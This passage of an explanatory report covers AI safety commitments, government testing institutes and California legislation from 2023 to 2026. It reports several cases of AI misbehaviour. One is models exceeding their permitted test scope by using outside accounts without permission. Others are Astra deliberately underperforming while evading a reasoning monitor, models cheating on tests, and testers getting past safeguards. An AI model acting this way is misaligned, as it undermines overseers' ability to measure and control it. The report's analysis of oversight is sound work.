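The third reason was that one company alone might not be able to provide the safeguards that the most capable models would need. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". This is the best of the three reasons for rewriting the list of safeguards, but it is a weaker reason for dropping the pause, because under the original policy a company that couldn't provide the safeguards was supposed to stop.

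An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge in 2023. Its reasoning in 2026 resembles that of a team in Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, where the team cuts its precautions because it expects to lose otherwise.

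The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls public targets rather than "hard commitments", and a risk report every three to six months. In some circumstances, outside experts must review the report with little or nothing blacked out. The reports should give outsiders new information, including where Anthropic falls short of its own advice to the industry. But they can't stop a model, which the old pledge was at least supposed to do.

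The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to these policies, argued more harshly in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that companies usually put shipping a model ahead of a commitment that conflicts with it. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Developers may copy each other's weaker practices as well as the good ones.

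### GPT-6 Astra reaches Critical

The wording of OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold led to a dispute before any model officially reached Critical. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project accused it of skipping the safeguards against misalignment that the framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown that ability. It conceded that its wording was ambiguous (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

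Each side can cite part of the text. OpenAI mentioned long periods of independent work when it described the risk, but its list of required safeguards called for protection against misalignment in any large-scale internal use of a High model, regardless of how long the model works independently.

After OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, several safety advocates thought those models had already reached the Critical threshold. A model reaches that threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

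Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought that on a plain reading the models had crossed the threshold, but said it was unclear whether the flaws they had used were severe enough. When Nolan (2026) asked OpenAI whether they had crossed it, for *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, the company didn't answer directly and pointed to a review under way. One of the two models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High and already released.

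OpenAI was quicker to apply the Critical label to its next model, Astra, which had not taken part in the July attack. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. At that level, the framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In his 2025 review, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz had interpreted Critical to mean that OpenAI should stop training the model and ideally return to an earlier version.

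OpenAI paused internal uses of Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and let the others continue. After the Hugging Face attack, it had separately paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the models it meant to release. That pause lasted two weeks. On 18 August, it said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its largest planned training run and many other tasks involving Astra were still on hold.

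These measures were expensive. OpenAI began monitoring every use of Astra with tools, which it estimated added about 20% to the computing cost of that work. Staff were supposed to pause the activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false.

OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September and released the model two days later. The evidence for the rating was strong. Without expert guidance, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and built a working attack in 29 hours. The browser version it attacked lacked some of the usual protections, so OpenAI's staff asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official version, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of a well-defended operating system within 12 hours.

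Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI could have cited those failures to argue for a rating of High, so it deserves some credit for choosing the stricter one. Mowshowitz agreed with OpenAI's rating in *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*.

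OpenAI released Astra to the public with limits on its hacking abilities. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around these limits, the model refused 91.5% of forbidden cybersecurity requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Only a small group of testers could use its advanced cybersecurity abilities at first, and defenders were to get wider access later. The advisory group made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were good enough.

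The framework, together with the Hugging Face attack, did affect a release. OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks. It is less clear whether the company kept its promise. It can argue that it specified stricter controls as soon as it suspected Critical abilities, so it only had to halt work that didn't meet them. But it was judging its own compliance against a standard it wrote while the model was nearly ready. It had also said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It was still rewriting the document when it held a briefing on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

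OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August, four days before it confirmed Astra's rating. It later disclosed that a new internal model, in training since 28 August, already outperformed any earlier model on OpenAI's tests. Mowshowitz concluded that if OpenAI could move a generation ahead that quickly, the pauses were "not going to end up meaning very much".

Astra also exposed a weakness in safety thresholds, which depend on models doing their best in tests. When researchers told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, its score fell from 85% to 69%. When they also told it to hide what it was doing, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught it on fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately got wrong. The same monitor caught GPT-5.6 Sol nearly every time. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if it did badly on purpose. The experiment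 doesn't show that Astra would do this without being told to. But a low score from a model that can hide this is weaker evidence of safety than the same score from an older one.

### Keeping a promise and making a demanding one

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked the 16 companies that had signed the 2023 commitments. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. They answered these from what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, though it had signed only about five months before the cut-off.

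Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of them scored zero. Those 11 may still have protected their models, since a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret and only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. Some signatories hardly develop models, and Meta was giving away the weights of its main models anyway.

High scores also need careful interpretation. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that yes-or-no questions lose information. For example, a company gets the same point for outside testing whether the testers had six months or a week. The study also couldn't establish whether the commitments had changed companies' behaviour.

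A company can therefore do well by keeping undemanding promises. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is closer to a judgment of whether companies are doing enough. In July 2026 its reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The table shows the overall grades and the grades for two of the areas. The existential safety area covers preparation for extreme dangers, such as losing control of AI.

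| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

OpenAI could score 83% and still get a C because the percentage mostly measures whether it published evidence of doing what it promised in 2023, while the grade reflects whether reviewers think its precautions are adequate. The grades depend on the reviewers' views, and the institute is itself a safety advocate. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) noted that the grades also don't certify how safely any particular model behaves. Still, Mistral's F for safety frameworks stands out because the company promised in Seoul to publish one by February 2025.

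Anthropic has the best grade for its framework even though it gave up the industry's most demanding promise, a pledge to pause. It changed the policy before its models reached the higher levels, so it never openly broke that pledge. OpenAI's critics say it broke a narrower promise about GPT-5.3-Codex. Counting broken promises would therefore favor Anthropic over OpenAI, but would not measure how much protection Anthropic's change removed.

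The difference matters more now that the law covers some of these promises. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, a large developer must publish a framework and can be fined for violating it. But the company still writes the framework and can change it. Johnston described the law as requiring little more than "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and honesty about following it. Fines for breaking a promise also give a company a reason to promise less. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework for its legal obligations in California and Europe, and kept the Preparedness Framework for its wider approach, which includes practices the law does not require.

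## Government testing institutes, 2023 to 2026

Under a safety framework, a developer tests its own models and decides what the results mean. In November 2023, Britain and the United States each announced a government institute that would test models separately from developers. Both were called AI Safety Institutes until 2025, when they became the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

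The testing is voluntary. A developer signs an agreement with an institute and gives its staff early access to a model, usually a near-final version. They test it for a limited time and tell the developer what they found. The developer decides whether to change anything, and the institute cannot veto the release, though it may later publish a report.

### The Bletchley promise

On 2 November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, British prime minister Rishi Sunak announced a "landmark agreement" for governments and AI companies to "work together on testing the safety of new AI models" before release (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*). A UK government press release presented this as a move away from leaving safety to the companies alone.

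The published text, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is much vaguer. In it, ten companies, ten countries and the European Union recognised the importance of collaborating on tests and acknowledged that governments had a growing role in seeing that outsiders test frontier models before and after deployment. But no company promised to hand over a particular model, by a particular date or in a particular form. China signed the summit's broader declaration but did not take part in the testing statement.

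In May 2023, Sunak persuaded the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to let British officials test models before release, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). He announced this in June as "early or priority access", which his staff then had to define. They asked for the models' weights, but the companies refused, partly because other governments might then ask for the same. Officials dropped the request when they realised they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface.

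They also worried that companies would watch the tests and adjust their models to pass. Under a compromise, the companies agreed not to log the tests or make individual testers identify themselves, and the testers agreed not to enter classified information. Testers can check whether a model could help someone with a dangerous virus by asking about a harmless one that requires the same skills.

In spring 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not given the British institute their models before release, and that only Google DeepMind had. The Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter summarised the report and noted that Anthropic had released Claude 3 without giving the institute time to test it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called testing before release "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

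On 17 April, Greg Clark, the chair of the House of Commons science committee, asked in Parliament whether the institute had seen the next models and whether developers had made the changes it requested. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, replied that the institute was testing models before release but that naming them would reveal commercially sensitive information, according to Hansard's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2024). In May the committee asked the government to list the models tested, any resulting changes and any changes that developers had refused to make. It also asked for the names of developers that had denied access, according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*.

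UK AISI responded to such doubts in 2024 by saying it had tested one frontier model before deployment and had seen "real engagement" from the leading companies. TIME later reported that the institute had tested Google's Gemini Ultra before release and found no significant new risks.

Greg Clark said in comments published by Wired-Gov that developers had agreed at Bletchley to submit new models. Sunak's speech supports this claim, but the published text of the agreement doesn't. The companies may not have done what Sunak thought they had promised, but the text was too vague to prove a breach.

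### The joint tests of 2024

The next agreements were more specific. On 29 August 2024, the US institute signed memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic that provided for access to major new models before and after release. The institute, housed in the federal standards agency NIST, also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) noted that the memoranda were not legally binding.

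The British institute had already tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June. An online critique, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, inferred that Anthropic had given the testers only the shallowest access, since the company would have mentioned anything deeper. The critique warned that testers with so little access could miss dangerous abilities that users would find later with more time and better techniques.

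That autumn the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1. In many of the tests, the model worked as an agent. It was given a goal and some software tools, took a step, received the result and continued until it succeeded or ran out of steps. Staff practised on a smaller set of tasks first to correct faults in their own setup that were limiting the model's performance.

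The table shows some results from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The figures in brackets are for the best older model the institutes tested for comparison.

| | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Release date | 22 October 2024 | 5 December 2024 |
| Institutes publish results | 19 November 2024 | 18 December 2024 |
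| Hacking challenges solved (US test) | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| Improving other AI models, where 100% is the best human result (US test) | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| Software engineering tasks solved (UK test) | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| General reasoning tasks solved (UK test) | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

Neither model did dramatically better than its predecessors in these tests. O1's main new strength was in cryptography challenges. In biology, Sonnet did much worse than human experts on most sets of questions, but with specialised software it beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences. The British institute did not publish its biology findings for either model.

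The least reassuring result was that the American testers got past Sonnet's safeguards in most cases with methods anyone could find online. The British testers could also get past them routinely. Both institutes told Anthropic their findings before the release, and there is no public sign that Anthropic postponed it. Releasing a model without delay after such findings is easier to defend if it has Sonnet's abilities than if it could seriously help an attacker. The institutes did not test o1's safeguards.

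Both sets of results came with caveats. The technical report on Sonnet by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) says the institutes had "a limited period of access" and that users would probably find more ways to improve the model's performance and evade its safeguards. The institutes also spent far less on each task than a person would have cost, so a determined user with more money might have got better results. The second report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) says the version of o1 they received had trouble using tools and lacked some of the protections planned for the public version.

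In both reports, the institutes told readers not to treat the results as an indication of whether a model was "safe or appropriate for release". This was honest, given the caveats, but it left the release decision entirely to the developers. Everyone else did not see the results until 28 days after Sonnet's release and 13 days after o1's.

### Repairs to safeguards

By 2025 the institutes were having a clearer effect on products. In May, UK AISI began looking for ways around OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those for GPT-5 and for ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for a user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers received prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of the AI systems that monitored users. OpenAI also switched off the system that would normally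 have banned the testers' accounts.

The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI would find a weakness, OpenAI would strengthen the safeguards, and UK AISI would test them again. UK AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports, some of which led OpenAI to change the product, correct how it enforced its rules or retrain its classifiers. UK AISI thought this had strengthened the safeguards substantially. By the end, an attacker would have needed sophisticated techniques and would probably have set off enough warnings to get banned.

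CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* reports that, before GPT-5's release, the institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities and OpenAI fixed them all. In its own account, OpenAI doesn't say how many it fixed before the release.

CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent and continued testing it after its release in July. It found two security flaws that an attacker could have combined with a way of manipulating the AI to control the computer systems available to the agent during a session and impersonate the user on websites where they were logged in. CAISI's demonstration attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day, but the product was already public.

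Anthropic gave both institutes early versions of the classifiers that screen requests to its models, along with the classifiers' scores, design documents and unprotected models. The institutes tested several versions of the classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before deployment, and found more weaknesses afterwards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes several ways testers disguised harmful requests. In one case, Anthropic restructured its safeguards because a simple patch would have left similar attacks possible.

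These are the companies' own accounts, published on the same day, and both companies had an interest in making voluntary cooperation look successful. But they admitted to embarrassing flaws and described specific repairs, which is good evidence that the institutes improved some safeguards, including some that customers already relied on.

### Whether a release date changed

Repairs don't have to delay a release, and neither company's account mentions a changed date. OpenAI wrote that its work with UK AISI was ongoing and not tied to any particular launch, and testing continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. This gave the testers more time than a single check before release would have, without requiring OpenAI to wait for them to finish.

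An institute's findings may have delayed a release without the public knowing. TIME found that the British institute often does not disclose its results or whether companies acted on them. OpenAI's safety committee formally requested two delays, and an institute's findings could have contributed, but the company has not said so.

Even when a developer restricts a model, the institute may not be the reason. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026, UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States that the company allowed to test it, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Security experts widely cited UK AISI's findings, but the institute published them six days after Anthropic announced the restriction.

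### Access, goodwill and unreliable results

Developers choose which models the institutes can examine and how closely. Google had shared Gemini Ultra with the British institute but did not share Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it in March 2025. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reported that 60 British lawmakers accused the company that August of breaking its 2024 safety commitments by releasing the model without key safety information. Those commitments included disclosing whether outside groups, such as government institutes, had taken part in testing.

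Testers' access to models can vary even within a single study. At UK AISI, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants in a simulated AI company. They could read the full written reasoning of the three Anthropic models, one of them an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.5. They could not read the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5, so they would have been less likely to notice if it had behaved well for a bad reason.

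An institute that depends on voluntary access also has a reason to avoid upsetting companies. TIME reported that, after the argument over model weights, British officials decided it was far more important to keep the companies friendly than to antagonise them. Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's chief scientist, agreed that such a relationship was hard to avoid in a "purely voluntary regime". Hersey (2025) observed in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* that OpenAI and Anthropic were building cosier relationships with the testing bodies.

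The published reports include unflattering findings about Sonnet's safeguards, so dependence on goodwill hasn't kept out all bad news. It is harder to know what the institutes have left out. UK AISI says it can't publish everything because the results often contain sensitive material. That is a good reason to withhold attack instructions, but a weaker one for not saying whether a developer fixed a problem.

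The institute also says its tests are not "government safety certificates". Irving told TIME that the science was too weak to rule out every risk, and that he would ask for model weights again if the institute needed them. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, and other insiders think governments must build this expertise to have any say in how the technology develops. In support of the arrangement, Anthropic argues that officials have national security knowledge it lacks, and OpenAI argues that lasting cooperation can achieve more than one-off tests before release.

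More access would not fix every problem with the tests. As Bengio and colleagues reported, models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test may not continue afterwards. Models can also cheat, which may make them look more capable than they are. In July 2026 UK AISI reported cheating in all its tests of hacking ability.

Deep access also has dangers. On 25 July 2026 UK AISI began a hacking test in which it gave models internet access and switched off some safeguards to measure their full abilities. In 19 incidents, models from OpenAI and another company went beyond the simulated networks they were supposed to attack. OpenAI (2026) reported that two of the incidents involved its GPT-5.6 Sol, which used real outside accounts and services without permission. UK AISI detected the activity three days after the test began and contained it within about an hour. It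 acknowledged that it had not clearly told the models how they could use the internet.

OpenAI responded by reviewing how it grants outside testers internet access and reduced safeguards. Some caution is reasonable after such an accident, but if developers give testers only heavily protected models, the institutes will learn less about what the models can do.

### New names and current agreements

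The British institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name on 14 February 2025. The government wanted it to concentrate on serious threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and to leave bias and free speech to others. In June the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its new mission put more emphasis on national security and on helping American industry.

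Release testing changed less than the institutes' new names suggest. Hacking and biology were already central to the joint tests of 2024, and UK AISI continued to study whether models might work against their developers, as in the work of Souly and colleagues.

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit the commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI plan. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* reports that the new agreements cover tests before and after release, and that developers "may" supply models with reduced or no safeguards. UK AISI has agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In June,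 a US executive order asked companies more generally to share previews of powerful models before release.

Foreign developers can still release open-weight models without showing them to either institute. UK AISI found in July 2026 that the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at hacking as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Even a perfect test of an American model would therefore give defenders only a few months' warning before anyone could download a model with similar hacking ability.

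By November 2026 CAISI had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its independence was in doubt. Its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A closer connection could help officials act quickly on a worrying result, but it could also make it harder for staff to report results the White House didn't want to hear.

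## Direct talks between the camps and the laws they shaped, 2023 to 2026

No law gives CAISI or UK AISI the power to stop a release. From 2023, safety advocates and their opponents argued over how dangerous AI was and what the law should require, first in an open letter and organised debates, then in legislatures.

### The pause letter

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including prominent AI researchers and executives, according to *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024).

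The signatories accepted continued work on existing systems. They wanted companies and academics to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Fortune (2023) reported that they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies wouldn't pause. The request concerned training, so a company could have agreed to it and still released any model it had already trained.

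No laboratory paused. Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder and the letter's organiser, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that he hadn't expected any to. He said executives were caught in a "race to the bottom". The letter did little to change that. Nobody had offered to check whether rivals had stopped training, nobody had named the outside experts, and no government had threatened to act. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced a new competitor, xAI, that July.

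To address the worry about rivals, the Future of Life Institute argued in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. That may have been true, but OpenAI's closest competitors were other American companies, and one of them, Anthropic, had released Claude on the same day as GPT-4. The institute also cited the 1970s halt to recombinant DNA experiments as a precedent, but most of the scientists who stopped that work had no product to sell.

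When the six months ran out, the institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) listed political results, including a stronger draft of the EU's AI law and hearings in the US Congress. The letter may have helped, though ChatGPT and GPT-4 would probably have alarmed politicians anyway. The shared protocols never appeared. Anthropic published the first safety framework that September, but it covered only Anthropic.

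### Two months of organised argument

While people were still signing the letter, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether better arguments could bring the two sides together (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). It recruited 22 people who disagreed about the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

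The 11 sceptics had all previously put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%. Nine were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, and two were subject experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the field. The organisers expected them to put the risk of catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, recommended many of them.

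The project ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant 31. Sceptics read essays making the case for concern and could question specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group and had to summarise that person's views. They then looked for "cruxes", questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers would change someone's estimate of the risk by 2100. Participants and organisers thought of about 250. They spent ten minutes forecasting each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four.

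| Estimated chance of catastrophe by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Sceptics, range | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Concerned, range | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by about five percentage points, but the debates may have caused little of that change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because politicians and the public were taking AI more seriously than they had expected. The sceptics' median rose while their mean fell, so as a group they didn't clearly move either way. The study also had no comparison group that followed the news that spring without taking part in the debates.

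The two groups seem to have understood each other. In a survey at the end, each group listed the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other group did. Some participants still complained of being misunderstood, so a deeper misunderstanding is possible, but it is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

They also agreed on more than their forecasts suggest. Both groups thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics saw a 30% chance of AI causing extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery, and the concerned group a 40% chance. Four questions divided them:

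- How soon will AI far exceed people at everything that matters? Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic 2450.
- How often will AI systems develop goals that could lead to human extinction?
- Would killing everyone still be difficult for a very advanced AI?
- How well will society respond to the danger?

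These differences came from different habits of thought. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group thought of the large mammals that died out after humans arrived. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, one reader suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history has to argue this way. Another agreed, but thought an argument is probably weak if people with a good forecasting record don't find it persuasive. That is reasonable, although most evidence of forecasters' skill comes from questions about the next two years rather than the next 77.

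One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median sceptic put the chance at 1% and the median concerned participant at 25%. Rosenberg and colleagues expected a clear answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

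The gap could even widen if evaluators found these abilities. A concerned participant with the alias Riley put the risk of catastrophe at 30%, and would have raised that to 35% after a positive finding or lowered it to about 24% after a negative one. A sceptic called Flint would have gone from 1.1% to 1.3% after a positive finding and stayed at 1.1% after a negative one. A positive finding would therefore widen the gap between the two by about five points, while a negative one would narrow it by about six. Other concerned participants thought a positive finding might lower the risk by frightening governments into acting.

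Some of this follows from arithmetic. A person who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% risk already amounts to a 0.1% risk.

The study is good evidence that two months of serious discussion may hardly change people's views on extinction risk. It is much weaker evidence about releases, because nobody asked the participants whether, for example, a company should delay a model for a month. One sceptic wrote that "a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of AI killing most of humanity as they would to a 25% chance. People with very different forecasts might therefore support the same precautions.

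### Agreeing on policy without agreeing on the risk

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, tried to find such precautions in October 2024. They had disagreed about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor had vetoed 17 days earlier, and they still did. But in Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), they agreed that AI companies should do four things:

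- Tell the public when a model in development first reaches a major new capability, as defined in the company's own safety plan. The government's AI Safety Institute could announce this without naming the company.
- Publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow.
- Publish safety cases, which are written arguments that a model will behave as intended or at least won't cause a catastrophe, with sensitive details removed.
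- Protect whistleblowers, starting from the wording in SB 1047.

Ball and Kokotajlo both thought the public couldn't sensibly decide how to regulate AI without knowing what companies were building. This argument doesn't depend on a forecast, because disclosure is a small burden if AI advances slowly and gives people some warning if it advances quickly. Under the first measure, outsiders would also learn about models that a company was still using only internally. But Ball and Kokotajlo specified that no regulator would have to approve a safety case, so a company could release a model even after outsiders pointed out a flaw in its argument.

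A larger group tried something similar in 2025. Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen had helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI quickly becomes far more capable than people. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had written *AI as Normal Technology*, which predicts gradual change, as with electricity. At a two-day workshop that July, some of them looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, couldn't find any. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, then drafted a joint statement, which the others revised until it represented their views.

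In it they use "strong AGI" to mean AI that can do virtually everything the best people can, only faster and more cheaply. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in November 2025, lists eleven points of agreement:

1. Until strong AGI exists, AI will be a normal technology.
2. Strong AGI in the near future would not be normal.
3. AI will soon match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks.
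4. AI may still fail at simple tasks, such as booking a flight, in 2029, and strong AGI may not arrive this decade.
5. AI will matter at least as much as the internet.
6. Nobody has solved alignment, the problem of making AI behave as people intend, so people should treat every system as possibly misaligned.
7. AI must not make important decisions or control critical systems, such as nuclear weapons.
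8. Developers should have to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should regularly evaluate models during and after training. Whistleblowers and outside researchers need more protection.
9. Governments should build the expertise to follow and test AI.
10. The spread of AI through the economy is generally good.
11. Rapid improvement of AI in secret would be dangerous.

The group made more progress than the forecasters of 2023 partly because it asked an easier question. It looked for actions that made sense under either view of the future, while the forecasters tried to settle which view was right.

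The eighth point goes further than Ball and Kokotajlo did by including independent audits. The seventh would restrict how people use AI, even after its release. But none of the eleven points would let an auditor or official stop a release. None of these writers ran a frontier developer, so their agreement doesn't show what companies would accept. The fights over legislation are better evidence of that.

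### SB 1047: a limit on releases

State senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced SB 1047 in early 2024. The final text, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024), covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year.

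The most important clause barred developers from releasing such a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". Such harms included mass casualties from a weapon and at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The same limit applied to internal deployment, except for training, testing and legal compliance.

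The developer would have made this judgment itself, without anyone's approval, and would have had until 30 days after a model's first release to send the attorney general a statement of compliance. But the attorney general could have asked a court to intervene. In its *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024), the Future of Life Institute explained that a judge could order a company to fix a serious vulnerability before selling the model any further, even if no critical harm had yet occurred. Employees who warned the attorney general about a model, possibly before its release, would also have had legal protection.

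Wiener weakened the bill that August. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Calvin wrote for one of the groups behind the bill, lists the changes. Wiener dropped a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division. He limited fines on developers to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat, and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care", a more familiar legal standard. Courts could still order a company to act, but the bill no longer mentioned deleting a model or shutting it down completely as remedies.

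Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* (2024) reported that Anthropic had proposed some of these changes. The company then gave the bill cautious support but still had concerns, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). One was "pre-harm enforcement", meaning action against a company before its model has hurt anyone. Safety advocates saw such action as largely the purpose of the bill.

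Meta, OpenAI and several Democratic members of Congress opposed SB 1047, while Musk and some prominent AI researchers supported it, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, and many young AI companies feared the bill would stifle innovation. Both houses of the legislature passed it in late August anyway.

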